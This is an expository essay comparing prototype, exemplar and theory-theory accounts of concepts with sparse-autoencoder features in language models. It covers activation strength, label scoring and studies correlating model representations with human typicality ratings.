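# Prototype, exemplar and theory accounts of concepts applied to neural network features

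## Three psychological theories of concepts, and what a network feature is

In cognitive science, "concept" usually means a mental representation of something in the world, such as birds, furniture or length, that people use to classify things and reason about them. Psychologists have disagreed for about fifty years about what information people store with a concept. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of what members of the category are usually like. According to exemplar theory, they store memories of particular members instead. According to theory-theory, they store a small set of causal beliefs about why members are the way they are.

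Artificial neural networks also sort things. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have extracted millions of components called features from language models. Each interpretable feature responds to a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. People's judgements about categories also come in degrees (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is), which raises the question of whether one of the three psychological theories also describes what features do.

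### The definitional theory and the findings against it

All three theories grew out of dissatisfaction with an older theory that a concept is a definition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, set out its assumptions. A person stores one description for a whole category, such as birds, rather than separate descriptions for robins and chickens. The description consists of attributes that are singly necessary, meaning that every member has each of them, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them is a member. A square, for example, is a closed figure with four sides of equal length and equal angles. A necessary attribute must also be part of what makes something a member. Even if no bachelor ever wore a wedding band, having a bare finger would not be part of what makes someone a bachelor.

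Much of the theory's appeal was that it explained learning, classification and reference with a single structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes it, people learn a concept by assembling the parts of its definition, they classify an item by checking each part against it, and the word refers to whatever the parts are true of. Laboratory work of the period also fit the theory. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, describes an influential 1956 study in which Bruner, Goodnow and Austin showed students 81 figures that differed on four dimensions, told them that one figure belonged to a class, and let them ask about others until they found the rule. But the experimenters had built those classes from rules, so success at the task is weak evidence about whether *fruit* or *furniture* has a rule.

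The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that many everyday words have no definition that fits every case. A game need not involve competition between teams (solitaire doesn't) or have a winner (ring-around-a-rosy doesn't). Smith and Medin considered this strong evidence but not proof, because someone might still find a definition.

Experiments gave stronger evidence against the view that concepts are definitions. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including bird, fruit, vehicle and furniture. The students rated how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category on a 7-point scale, with 1 for a very good example. They agreed closely. When Rosch split the students at random into halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher, and in nine of the ten categories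 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1. She had already found in 1973 that such ratings predict how fast people verify sentences of the form "a robin is a bird". Reviewing later work in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she reported that people invariably respond "true" faster for more typical members of natural-language categories. Typicality also affects how well a member's name can replace the category's name in a sentence. In a sentence about twenty or so birds that perch on the telephone wires and twitter in the morning, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ludicrous.

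A definition alone predicts none of this, since a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does. A defender of definitions could still add an account of how people apply them, in which some members take longer to check than others. Smith and Medin pointed out that response times depend on both what a person stores and how the person processes it.

Penguins are atypical birds, but that does not make them birds only to some degree. Rosch's scale does not separate typicality from membership, because her instructions assigned a 7 both to items that fit the category very poorly and to items that are not members at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked about membership directly. Thirty college students judged 540 pairs of item and category in two sessions. They were consistent about chairs (furniture) and cucumbers (not furniture), but they disagreed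 about items like bookends, both with one another and often with their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundary. Their results are evidence for graded membership at the edges of a category, but not for the claim that penguins are only partly birds.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) investigated why some members of a category, such as robins among birds, are more typical than others. They tested an idea from Wittgenstein, that members of a category may be linked by overlapping attributes even if no single attribute belongs to all of them. Four items with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE form such a chain. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute one point for every item that has it, then added up the points of an item's attributes to get its score. In this chain, A and E get 1 point each and the other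 attributes get 2, so the two middle items score 4 and the two outer ones score 3.

Rosch and Mervis then had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories, with a minute and a half for each. Four of the categories had a single attribute common to all 20 members, and two had none. Even a common attribute could be useless as a definition, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit and of much else. But the family resemblance scores were closely related to typicality, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 in the six categories. A rank correlation measures how well the orders of two lists of scores agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for an exact reversal.

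The same data suggest why definitions seem plausible. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2, so anyone who thinks of cars and trucks when they hear "vehicle" will feel sure that all vehicles have a lot in common.

How often people see an item has some effect on how typical it seems, but it is not the main influence, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. People see more robins than penguins, but they may see rugs as often as tables, and a table is much more typical furniture. Artificial categories allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls how often each item appears. Rosch reported that with frequency held constant, response times still depended on an item's place in the structure of the category.

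### Three replacements for the definition

None of these results settles what people store. Rosch complained that readers kept overlooking that facts about typicality constrain theories of representation but do not determine which one is correct. She named remembered exemplars as one of several ways people could come to make graded judgements.

According to prototype theory, a person stores a single summary of the attributes that a category's members tend to have. Common attributes get more weight, and none has to be necessary for membership. A new item belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the summary. The theory mainly aims to explain typicality. On this account, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it matches the summary of birds on more attributes. The theory got its name and some of its intuitive appeal from a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele, which Hampton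 recounts. They made two random patterns of nine dots, the prototypes, and assigned other patterns to class A or class B according to which prototype they resembled. People who had trained on the other patterns could easily classify the prototypes, which they had never seen, and this suggests that they had worked out an average.

The exemplar theory says that people store individual instances of a category rather than an average. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person might store a metal spoon and a wooden spoon as instances of what a spoon is. People then put a new object in the category whose stored members it most resembles. The theory also explains why a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, since a robin resembles more of the birds a person remembers. It most naturally explains how particular past cases affect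 new judgements. Hampton reports that in learning experiments, some participants memorise which items belong in which category and judge new items by their similarity to these. Stored instances also preserve combinations of features. If someone's wooden spoons are mostly large and her metal ones mostly small, her memories keep that link between size and material, which would be lost if she averaged each feature separately.

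Prototype and exemplar theories are both based on similarity, while the theory-theory is motivated by cases where similarity misleads. On this account, a person stores causal and explanatory beliefs, for instance that a virus gives people with flu their runny noses, and classifies an item by asking which kind would account for its attributes. The theory draws on a finding from developmental psychology. Keil (1989, cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry) found that children reliably say an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat. If the children went by resemblance to a typical cat, or to the cats they remember, they should have said "cat".

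### Classifying things and referring to them

Psychologists who ask what a concept is usually want to know which body of information people use to classify things, and the three theories answer that question. Philosophers have more often asked what it takes to have a concept and what makes it refer to one kind of thing rather than another. They also disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them), or abstract objects (such as the meanings of words).

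While the definitional theory was accepted, one answer could serve both inquiries, since people could use the definition to classify things, and it also fixed what the word referred to. Without definitions, the two inquiries need separate answers. Hampton gives the example of someone who believes that snakes are slimy. On a view now common among philosophers, reference depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head, so she can have the right concept of a snake, and refer to snakes, while holding a false belief about them. Shea keeps the word "concept" for the representation and calls the information that comes with it a "conception".

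Whether a network feature works like a prototype is the psychologist's question. If a feature for bridges did work that way, we still wouldn't know whether the network has the concept of a bridge or refers to bridges.

### From a network's internal state to a feature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token and each stage of processing, the model's internal state is a list of numbers, called a vector. Three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. In the same way, 512 numbers specify a point or arrow in a 512-dimensional space, which we can't picture but which follows the same arithmetic. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers.

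Each number in the list is the output of one unit, or neuron, and often no single subject explains what makes it rise. This makes it hard to interpret the list one number at a time, which would be the simplest method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more subjects than it has neurons by giving each subject its own direction, spread over many neurons.

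If so, the task is to recover the directions, and Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to take the model's internal state apart and put it together again. Its first half, the encoder, turns the internal state $x$ into a list of activation strengths, one for each feature:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the internal state as a weighted sum of directions:

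$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of it to add. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the activation strengths, so that most features are zero for most inputs.

For example, let the internal state be $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and let $b_d = (1, 1, 0)$. Subtracting $b_d$ from $x$ gives $(2, 0, 2)$. If a feature's row of weights is $(0.5, -1, 1)$, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $1 + 0 + 2 = 3$. If the feature's constant in $b_e$ is $-1$, adding it gives 2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the activation strength is 2. A weaker input of the same sort, $(2, 1, 1)$, gives 0.5. The input $(1, 2, 1)$ gives $-1$, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive. To rebuild $x$, the feature's direction is multiplied by its activation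 strength and added to $b_d$. If the direction is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the result is $(2.2, 1, 1.6)$, and other features would have to supply the remaining $(0.8, 0, 0.4)$.

The encoder's sum resembles cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are. Cosine similarity divides the same sum by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For $(2, 0, 2)$ and the row of weights, it is about 0.71. Activation strength also grows with the length of the input, and it is harder to interpret as a measure than to compute.

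Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. (Their encoder omits the subtraction of $b_d$, and they multiply each activation strength by the length of the feature's decoder vector.) Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The rebuilt states accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features may leave out as much as a third of what the model's state contains. It is also unclear whether the model itself works with these units. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

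The word "feature" has different meanings in psychology and interpretability. Smith and Medin use it for properties of an object, such as a square's four sides and equal angles; "attribute" is a less ambiguous word for these. In interpretability, a feature is a direction in a network's internal space, and it may respond to a property or to a whole category. One that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" responds to text about bridges, tunnels, an aqueduct and an underwater rail tube, a collection much like Rosch and Mervis's vehicles. So when psychologists say that a prototype is made up of features, they mean attributes within one category. But if a network feature is a prototype, that single direction is the entire summary of the category.

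## What the strength of a feature's activation measures

If a bird feature were a summary of what birds are like, typical birds should activate it more strongly than atypical ones. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one feature responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. This resembles the ratings that Rosch's students gave, with the bridge in the place of the robin. But typicality is only one of at least five things that could make a feature's activation rise and fall.

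### Five readings of activation strength

If strength measures typicality, a penguin will activate a bird feature only weakly, even when the text makes clear what a penguin is. If it measures degree of membership, penguins and robins will activate the feature equally, since both are fully birds. Only borderline items will then produce intermediate activation, as bookends, an example from *Natural categories*, would for a furniture feature.

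Strength might instead measure confidence, meaning how likely it is, given the text, that the subject is present. "Robin was at the window again" could be about a bird or a person, so a bird feature would respond weakly to it, even though robins are typical birds. Or strength might measure amount or intensity, meaning how much of the subject the text contains or how large a part it plays in what the model is processing. Some subjects, such as anger, naturally come in degrees. It is less clear what a greater intensity of Golden Gate Bridge would be, other than more mentions or a longer discussion of the bridge.

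Finally, some of the variation may be error. The SAE may have failed to separate two subjects that the model keeps apart. The model itself can also cause interference, because a network with more features than dimensions can't put all the feature directions at right angles to each other. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, an internal state of length 20 along one also has a component of length 2 along the other. A feature could then activate weakly on an unrelated subject.

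More than one of these readings can be true of the same feature, and different features may follow different ones.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a feature's subject is reliably present when the feature is active, a property they called specificity. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features and asked another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the feature's label. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text that activated the feature, a 2 that it was loosely related to that text or related to the words near it, a 1 that it was only vaguely or distantly related, and a 0 that it was completely irrelevant. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They chose the four features because their labels were straightforward, so the results may not hold for the millions of others.

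Inputs that activated the features strongly scored highly, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations without choosing between them. The model might use strength to represent its confidence that the subject is present. The feature might respond most to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have separated subjects imperfectly, or directions might interfere with one another. Or the label might be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low strengths. It can be hard to choose even in a single case. For example, the transit infrastructure feature responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues present this as a weak activation that is still related to the label, presumably because a through-hole is a sort of tunnel. But one could just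 as easily call it a mistake.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also a poor test of typicality, because typicality compares members of a category and there is only one Golden Gate Bridge. The feature could represent a wider category, such as famous landmarks, with the bridge as its most typical member, but that new label would need its own test. Transit infrastructure is a category with several kinds of members, including trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but the rubric rates how well a text fits the label, not which member is the better example.

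Most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are weak. In online discussion of the study, critics pointed out that by Claude 3 Opus's own ratings, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Readers could miss this because the study displayed examples at evenly spaced strengths, which gives the few strong activations as much room as the many weak ones. Templeton and colleagues had already said that they expected very weak activations to mean little, and that setting these to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. They also argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. If later stages of the model also use the weak activations, however, a label that covers only the bridge would leave out most of what the feature does.

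The median rating of 0 fits poorly with the typicality reading. Atypical members are still members, so most of the texts that activate a feature should have something to do with its category. The confidence reading fits slightly better, because a detector that is only 10% sure should be wrong nine times in ten. But a text is rated 0 when nothing in it suggests the bridge, and weak responses to such texts look more like errors, or like a sign that the feature is mislabeled.

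Features can also be inactive when their subject is present. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary notes by Anthropic's interpretability team, includes a test of sensitivity, which is how often a feature is active when its subject is present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the four subjects. The bridge was too rare to test. The other three features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive on most of the passages where their subjects were present, including some rated highly relevant. The brain science feature didn't respond to any token of a passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system, which was rated 10, and the tourist attraction feature didn't respond to a passage about Angkor Wat, which was rated 9.

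Angkor Wat is a clearly identified and very good example of a monument that tourists visit, so typicality, membership and confidence all predict a strong response. Anthropic suggested that several features may together represent a broad subject. It found another feature, for the history of tourist attractions, that was active in every passage rated 9 or more. If subjects are spread across features like this, comparing a single feature's strengths with typicality ratings tests only part of the category.

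### Intensity as scaling

The same notes contain the clearest statement of the intensity reading. Chris Olah, writing for Anthropic about what makes a representation linear, proposed a requirement he called "intensity as scaling". Under this proposal, changing a vector's length without changing its direction changes only the intensity of what it represents, and representing something else requires a different direction. Olah added that he was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

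If he is right, robins and penguins should differ in direction. A bird feature might still respond less to penguins, because their vector points further away from the feature's own, but the drop would not mean a lower intensity of bird. Activation strength alone can't show whether a drop comes from direction or intensity. In the earlier worked example, the vector $(2, 0, 2)$ gave a feature with the weights $(0.5, -1, 1)$ a strength of 2. The vector $(6, 0, 0)$ would give the same strength, because it is less aligned with the weights (a cosine similarity of 0.33, against 0.71 for the first) but more than twice as long.

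Steering experiments, in which researchers set a feature's strength by hand, give the intensity reading some support. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so more activation did make the bridge more prominent in the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the result is weak evidence about what the difference between a third and two thirds of the maximum means.

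A year later the team still had no settled view of small activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) mentions two possible sources, the model's low confidence and imperfections in the SAE, while discussing why English and French versions of a text share more of their active features as the text gets longer. Spurious small activations might distort the comparison, or the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads. The researchers compared the first and last sentences of paired paragraphs, which are equally long on average. The last sentences shared more features, which favours the second explanation. The test did not try to separate low confidence from SAE error, so either could still cause small activations in general.

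A model could also represent its confidence somewhere else. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper on identifying a network's thoughts, raises the possibility of a unit that encodes the model's uncertainty. A network with such a unit would not need the strength of its bird feature to represent confidence.

### Scoring labels across the range of strengths

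Interpretability researchers often have a language model write a label for each feature and then score the label. Some of these scores depend on activation strength. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gave Google's Gemini Flash passages in which each token was marked with its activation strength on a scale from 0 to 10. The model wrote a label and then used it to predict the strength at every token of the same passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, so ranking the tokens correctly by strength could raise a label's score.

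A label that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports an early check of how well labels from the top activations explain the whole range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels from top activations alone were often concise and accurate for those examples but missed much of what the feature responds to. When examples came from each tenth of the activation distribution, the labels could become too broad to be meaningful. If weak activations were simply atypical members of a category, one would expect the category's name to cover both weak and strong activations.

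Paulo and colleagues also proposed to score labels only on whether they predict that a feature is active. They reasoned that features are inactive on almost all text, so most of the variance could be captured by a predictor with two outputs: the feature's average active strength when the subject is present, and zero when it is absent. Sparsity alone does not guarantee this. For a feature that is rarely active, the share of the variance that even a perfect predictor of this kind captures is close to

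$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the active strengths and $s$ is their standard deviation. How rarely the feature is active drops out of the formula. If all its activations are about equally strong, the share is close to 1. But suppose that out of every 100 activations, 90 have a strength of 1 and ten have a strength of 10. Then $m$ is 1.9, $s^2$ is 7.29, and the predictor captures only about a third of the variance. The part it misses is the part that matters here, because it contains any difference between robins and penguins.

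Many later scores also ignore how strongly a feature activates. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, has a language model predict which passages activate a feature, and the score is the fraction of these yes-or-no predictions that are correct, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each label on four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown patterns, defines a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. On all of these measures, a "birds" label would get the same score whether robins or penguins activated the feature more strongly.

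*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same yes-or-no question but reported results separately for each tenth of the activation range. Transcoders are like SAEs, but they learn to predict the output of part of a network from its input instead of reconstructing a single state. Labels for transcoder features stayed more accurate at low strengths than labels for SAE features. So at least some of the looseness at low strengths seems to depend on how researchers extract the features, which favours error as an explanation. But the comparison is imperfect because the two methods produce different features.

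### Four cases that separate the readings

Atypical items are often harder to recognise, so typicality and confidence usually correlate, and we can only distinguish them in unusual cases. The table shows how a bird feature should respond under each reading in three such cases, and how an odd-number feature should respond in a fourth.

| Case | Typicality | Degree of membership | Confidence | Amount or intensity | Error |
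|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly identified penguin | Weak | Strong | Strong | Depends on how much of the text is about it | Weak if a penguin feature has taken over |
| "Robin was at the window again" | Strong, if the model takes Robin for a bird | Strong, on the same condition | Weak | Weak, for a single mention | Could reflect overlap with first names |
| A passage dense with birds | Depends which birds | Strong, but no stronger than for one bird | Strong | Strongest | Other active features may interfere |
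| 3 and 447 as odd numbers | 3 stronger | Equal | Equal, unless the model is less sure of 447 | Equal | A gap could reflect overlap with small numbers |

The penguin and the ambiguous robin are the most useful pair because typicality and confidence rank them in opposite orders. A weak response to the penguin would still need a further check, since a penguin feature could have replaced the bird feature. Researchers call this absorption, where a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has replaced it.

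An SAE usually computes activation strength separately for each token, so a passage that mentions many birds might activate the feature at many tokens without activating it more strongly at any of them. The chunk-level SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* work on an average over the whole passage, so their activation strengths would be more likely to rise with the number of birds. A researcher who tests the amount reading therefore has to decide first whether to measure the peak activation, the average or the number of active tokens.

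Neither Templeton and colleagues nor the studies that score labels ran these comparisons. The closest evidence about the last row comes from people.

### Graded ratings for odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, used odd and even numbers to attack an argument that many psychologists had drawn from Rosch's work:

1. People respond to a category in a graded way, rating some members as better examples and verifying them faster.
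2. If people respond to a category in a graded way, their concept of it has the structure of a prototype.
3. So their concept of the category has the structure of a prototype.

They repeated Rosch's rating and timing experiments with four of the usual categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). For both kinds, people gave graded ratings and verified the better examples faster. For example, they rated 8 a better even number than 34. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report that all of them said membership was not a matter of degree for even numbers, and many said the same about fruit. The participants still tended to rate 8 above 34.

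The first premise is therefore true of even numbers. But people can state the definition of an even number, so the conclusion seems false. If it is false, the second premise must be false too. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an experiment that gives the same kind of result for fruit and for plane geometry figures can't reveal how people's concepts of either are structured.

One could reply that people have both a definition and a prototype of even numbers. Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory of this sort, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quick identification. On this theory, graded responses would be evidence of a prototype in the identification procedure but not evidence that membership depends on the prototype, so the second premise would survive in a weaker form.

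Laurence and Margolis also argue that people may think robins show more of the usual signs of being a bird than ostriches do, without thinking that robins are birds to a greater degree. The signs are evidence of membership, and something can show more of them without being more of a member. Armstrong and colleagues had taken prototype theory to mean that people think membership itself comes in degrees, as height does.

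Another reply is that people may not treat these categories as all-or-none. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd and that people often reject scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, as triangles. They made these errors without time pressure and even when they could state the definition in full. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798. If some people's concept of an even number doesn't work like a definition, their graded ratings are no counterexample to the second premise. But someone can know a rule and apply it badly. The odd first two digits of 798 could mislead even a person who knows that only the last digit matters.

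The second premise is much weaker for network features than for people. Rosch's participants and those of Armstrong and colleagues rated how good an example something was, whereas an SAE's encoder produces a range of positive numbers whatever the feature detects. A feature active on every odd number and nothing else would have as sharp a boundary as any definition, but its strengths for 3 and 447 would still differ unless the two internal states happened to give the same sum. Graded activation therefore can't be evidence that a feature is a prototype. The order of the strengths could be evidence if typical members activated the feature most strongly in texts that were equally clear and equally detailed about them. Testing this requires a comparison with human ratings of typicality.

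## Whether models reproduce human judgements of typicality

Researchers have compared human typicality ratings with an image network's response to photographs, the distances between a language model's vectors, the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and the ratings it produces when prompted. Agreement ranges from none to a correlation of about 0.6, depending mostly on which measure they used.

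Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, found that image networks trained only to classify could reliably predict how typical of its category people would find a photographed object. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested language models against Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings. They measured the probability a model assigns to a category's name after an item's name, such as "bird" after "robin" or "penguin". The correlations with human ratings were modest, between 0.24 and 0.41, according to a summary in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025).

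### Distances between a model's vectors

In the largest comparison, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitised three sets of human data covering 1,049 items in 34 categories: 48 items from Rosch's 1973 work, 552 from her 1975 study, and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg. They then took internal vectors for these items from more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They couldn't include GPT-5 or Claude, because the method needs access to a model's internal vectors.

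The model looks up an input vector for each item before any processing, then computes another vector at every later layer. To get the later vectors, Shani and colleagues had the model read the item in a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

They first tested whether the vectors fall into human categories. An algorithm called k-means sorted the items into clusters of nearby vectors, with as many clusters as there were human categories. To score the match, one can ask how much learning an item's cluster reduces one's uncertainty about its category. This quantity is the mutual information, $I(U;V)$, where $U$ is the sorting into human categories and $V$ is the sorting into clusters. But small clusters inflate it. If every item had a cluster to itself, the cluster would reveal the category perfectly, even though the model had grouped nothing. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects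 for this:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\max(H(U), H(V)) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information of random sortings with the same cluster sizes, and $H$ is the uncertainty about which group an item falls in. An AMI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance.

At each model's best layer, the AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The input vectors probably score lower than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a mean AMI of about 0.45, but the detailed results list 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. Much of the category structure in recent models therefore seems to appear only after the model has processed the word in a sentence.

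To test typicality, Shani and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. The table shows some of the results. Word2Vec is a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector. The CLIP model in the table is the text half of a system trained on images and captions. Gemma, Llama and Qwen are decoder models, which predict the next token, as chatbots do.

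| Model | Rosch 1973, input vectors | Rosch 1975, input vectors | McCloskey and Glucksberg, input vectors | Rosch 1975, layer with the highest AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | (one vector only) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
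| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Shani and colleagues' headline figure for BERT, 0.38, comes from their smallest dataset. Most decoder models scored below 0.15 on their input vectors, and larger models did not do consistently better. The layers that best separate categories tended to match human typicality judgements less well than the input vectors did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn which things belong together but miss most of the structure within each category.

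They explain this by saying that models compress information more aggressively than people do. To test the explanation, they scored each way of sorting the items by adding the information that a cluster carries about its items to the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, with lower scores being better. Clusters from every model scored lower than the human categories. However, k-means looks for the clusters that minimise this squared distance in the model's own space, whereas human categories such as *furniture* were not chosen to do so. This gave the clusters a large advantage, so I would not conclude much about human concepts from the difference.

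Shani and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't choose between prototype and exemplar theory. Their data couldn't distinguish the two, since both predict that robins are more typical birds than penguins.

### Overlap between sets of active features

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated both tests with SAE features. These are supposed to be more interpretable than raw vectors, so one might expect them to match human categories more closely.

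The model again read "This is a robin." For each token of the item's name, an SAE computed the activation strengths of its features, and Bolik and colleagues collected every feature with a strength above zero into a set, $S(\text{robin})$. They did the same for the category's name and measured how far the two sets overlap:

$$s(w, w') = \frac{|S(w) \cap S(w')|}{|S(w) \cup S(w')|}$$

The top line is the number of features that both words activate, and the bottom line is the number that at least one activates. If "robin" activates four features, "bird" activates three, and they share two, the overlap is 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

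The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, with an SAE of about 16,000 features. Its feature sets recovered category boundaries slightly less well than its raw vectors, with a best AMI of 0.42 against 0.47. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B (0.30 against 0.43), but for Gemma 3 27B the feature sets did better than the raw vectors (0.44 against 0.40).

Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by their overlap with the category's name and compared the results with human typicality rankings. The correlations fluctuated around zero for most categories. Appendices extend the test to eight models, including Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, with several SAEs for most of them. The correlations remained weak across models, layers and types of SAE.

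The rankings from feature sets correlated with the rankings from the raw vectors at the same layer. So the SAEs seem to have preserved much of the model's similarity ranking, and the mismatch with human judgements was already present in the raw vectors.

### What the weak correlations leave open

Neither study measured how strongly a bird feature responds to robins and penguins. Bolik and colleagues came closer, but they counted a feature as active whether its strength was 0.1 or 10. If "robin" and "penguin" activated the same features, they would overlap equally with "bird", even if the bird feature were a hundred times stronger for "robin". Their test therefore ignores the differences in strength that could amount to a typicality effect.

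The overlap also mixes the bird feature with every other feature that the words activate. Some of these may respond to spelling, grammar or the fact that a word is a general term. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it compares whole vectors. A model could represent how typical each bird is along one direction that barely affects the similarity between "robin" and "bird".

The vector for the word "bird" may also not be the right thing to compare with, since it need not be the sort of summary that prototype theory describes. An average of the vectors for many birds would be a more obvious choice. It is unclear which of these Shani and colleagues used, because their main text describes a comparison with the category's name, while the captions to their detailed results describe one with the centre of the category.

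Comparing a category's members with their average can recover typicality if the vectors are suitable. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) derived vectors with a few interpretable dimensions from people's behaviour, without a language model. It averaged the vectors of a category's members, then took the dot product of each member's vector with that average. The median correlation between these dot products and typicality ratings was 0.55. It would be worth running the same calculation on a language model's activation strengths, this time keeping their numerical values.

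Another worry applies only to Shani and colleagues, who seem to have calculated one correlation for all the items in a dataset rather than one for each category. With 48 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.285 to be statistically significant, and they mark 0.301 as significant but not 0.280, which fits a single calculation over all 48. Pooling can hide agreement within categories. Suppose a model orders robin, sparrow and penguin correctly, and also chair, table and rug, but all three birds are closer to "bird" than any of the furniture is to "furniture". The rank correlation within each category is 1, but if people give the two groups matching ratings, the correlation across all six items is only 0.48. With ten large categories whose similarities didn't overlap, it would be about 0.1, which is roughly what many decoder models scored.

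But pooling can't fully explain the weak correlations, because Bolik and colleagues also found weak correlations when they tested raw vectors one category at a time. These correlations varied a lot between categories, and small categories may be part of the reason. Rosch's 1973 data has an average of six items per category, and a rank correlation over six items can easily be strongly positive or negative by chance.

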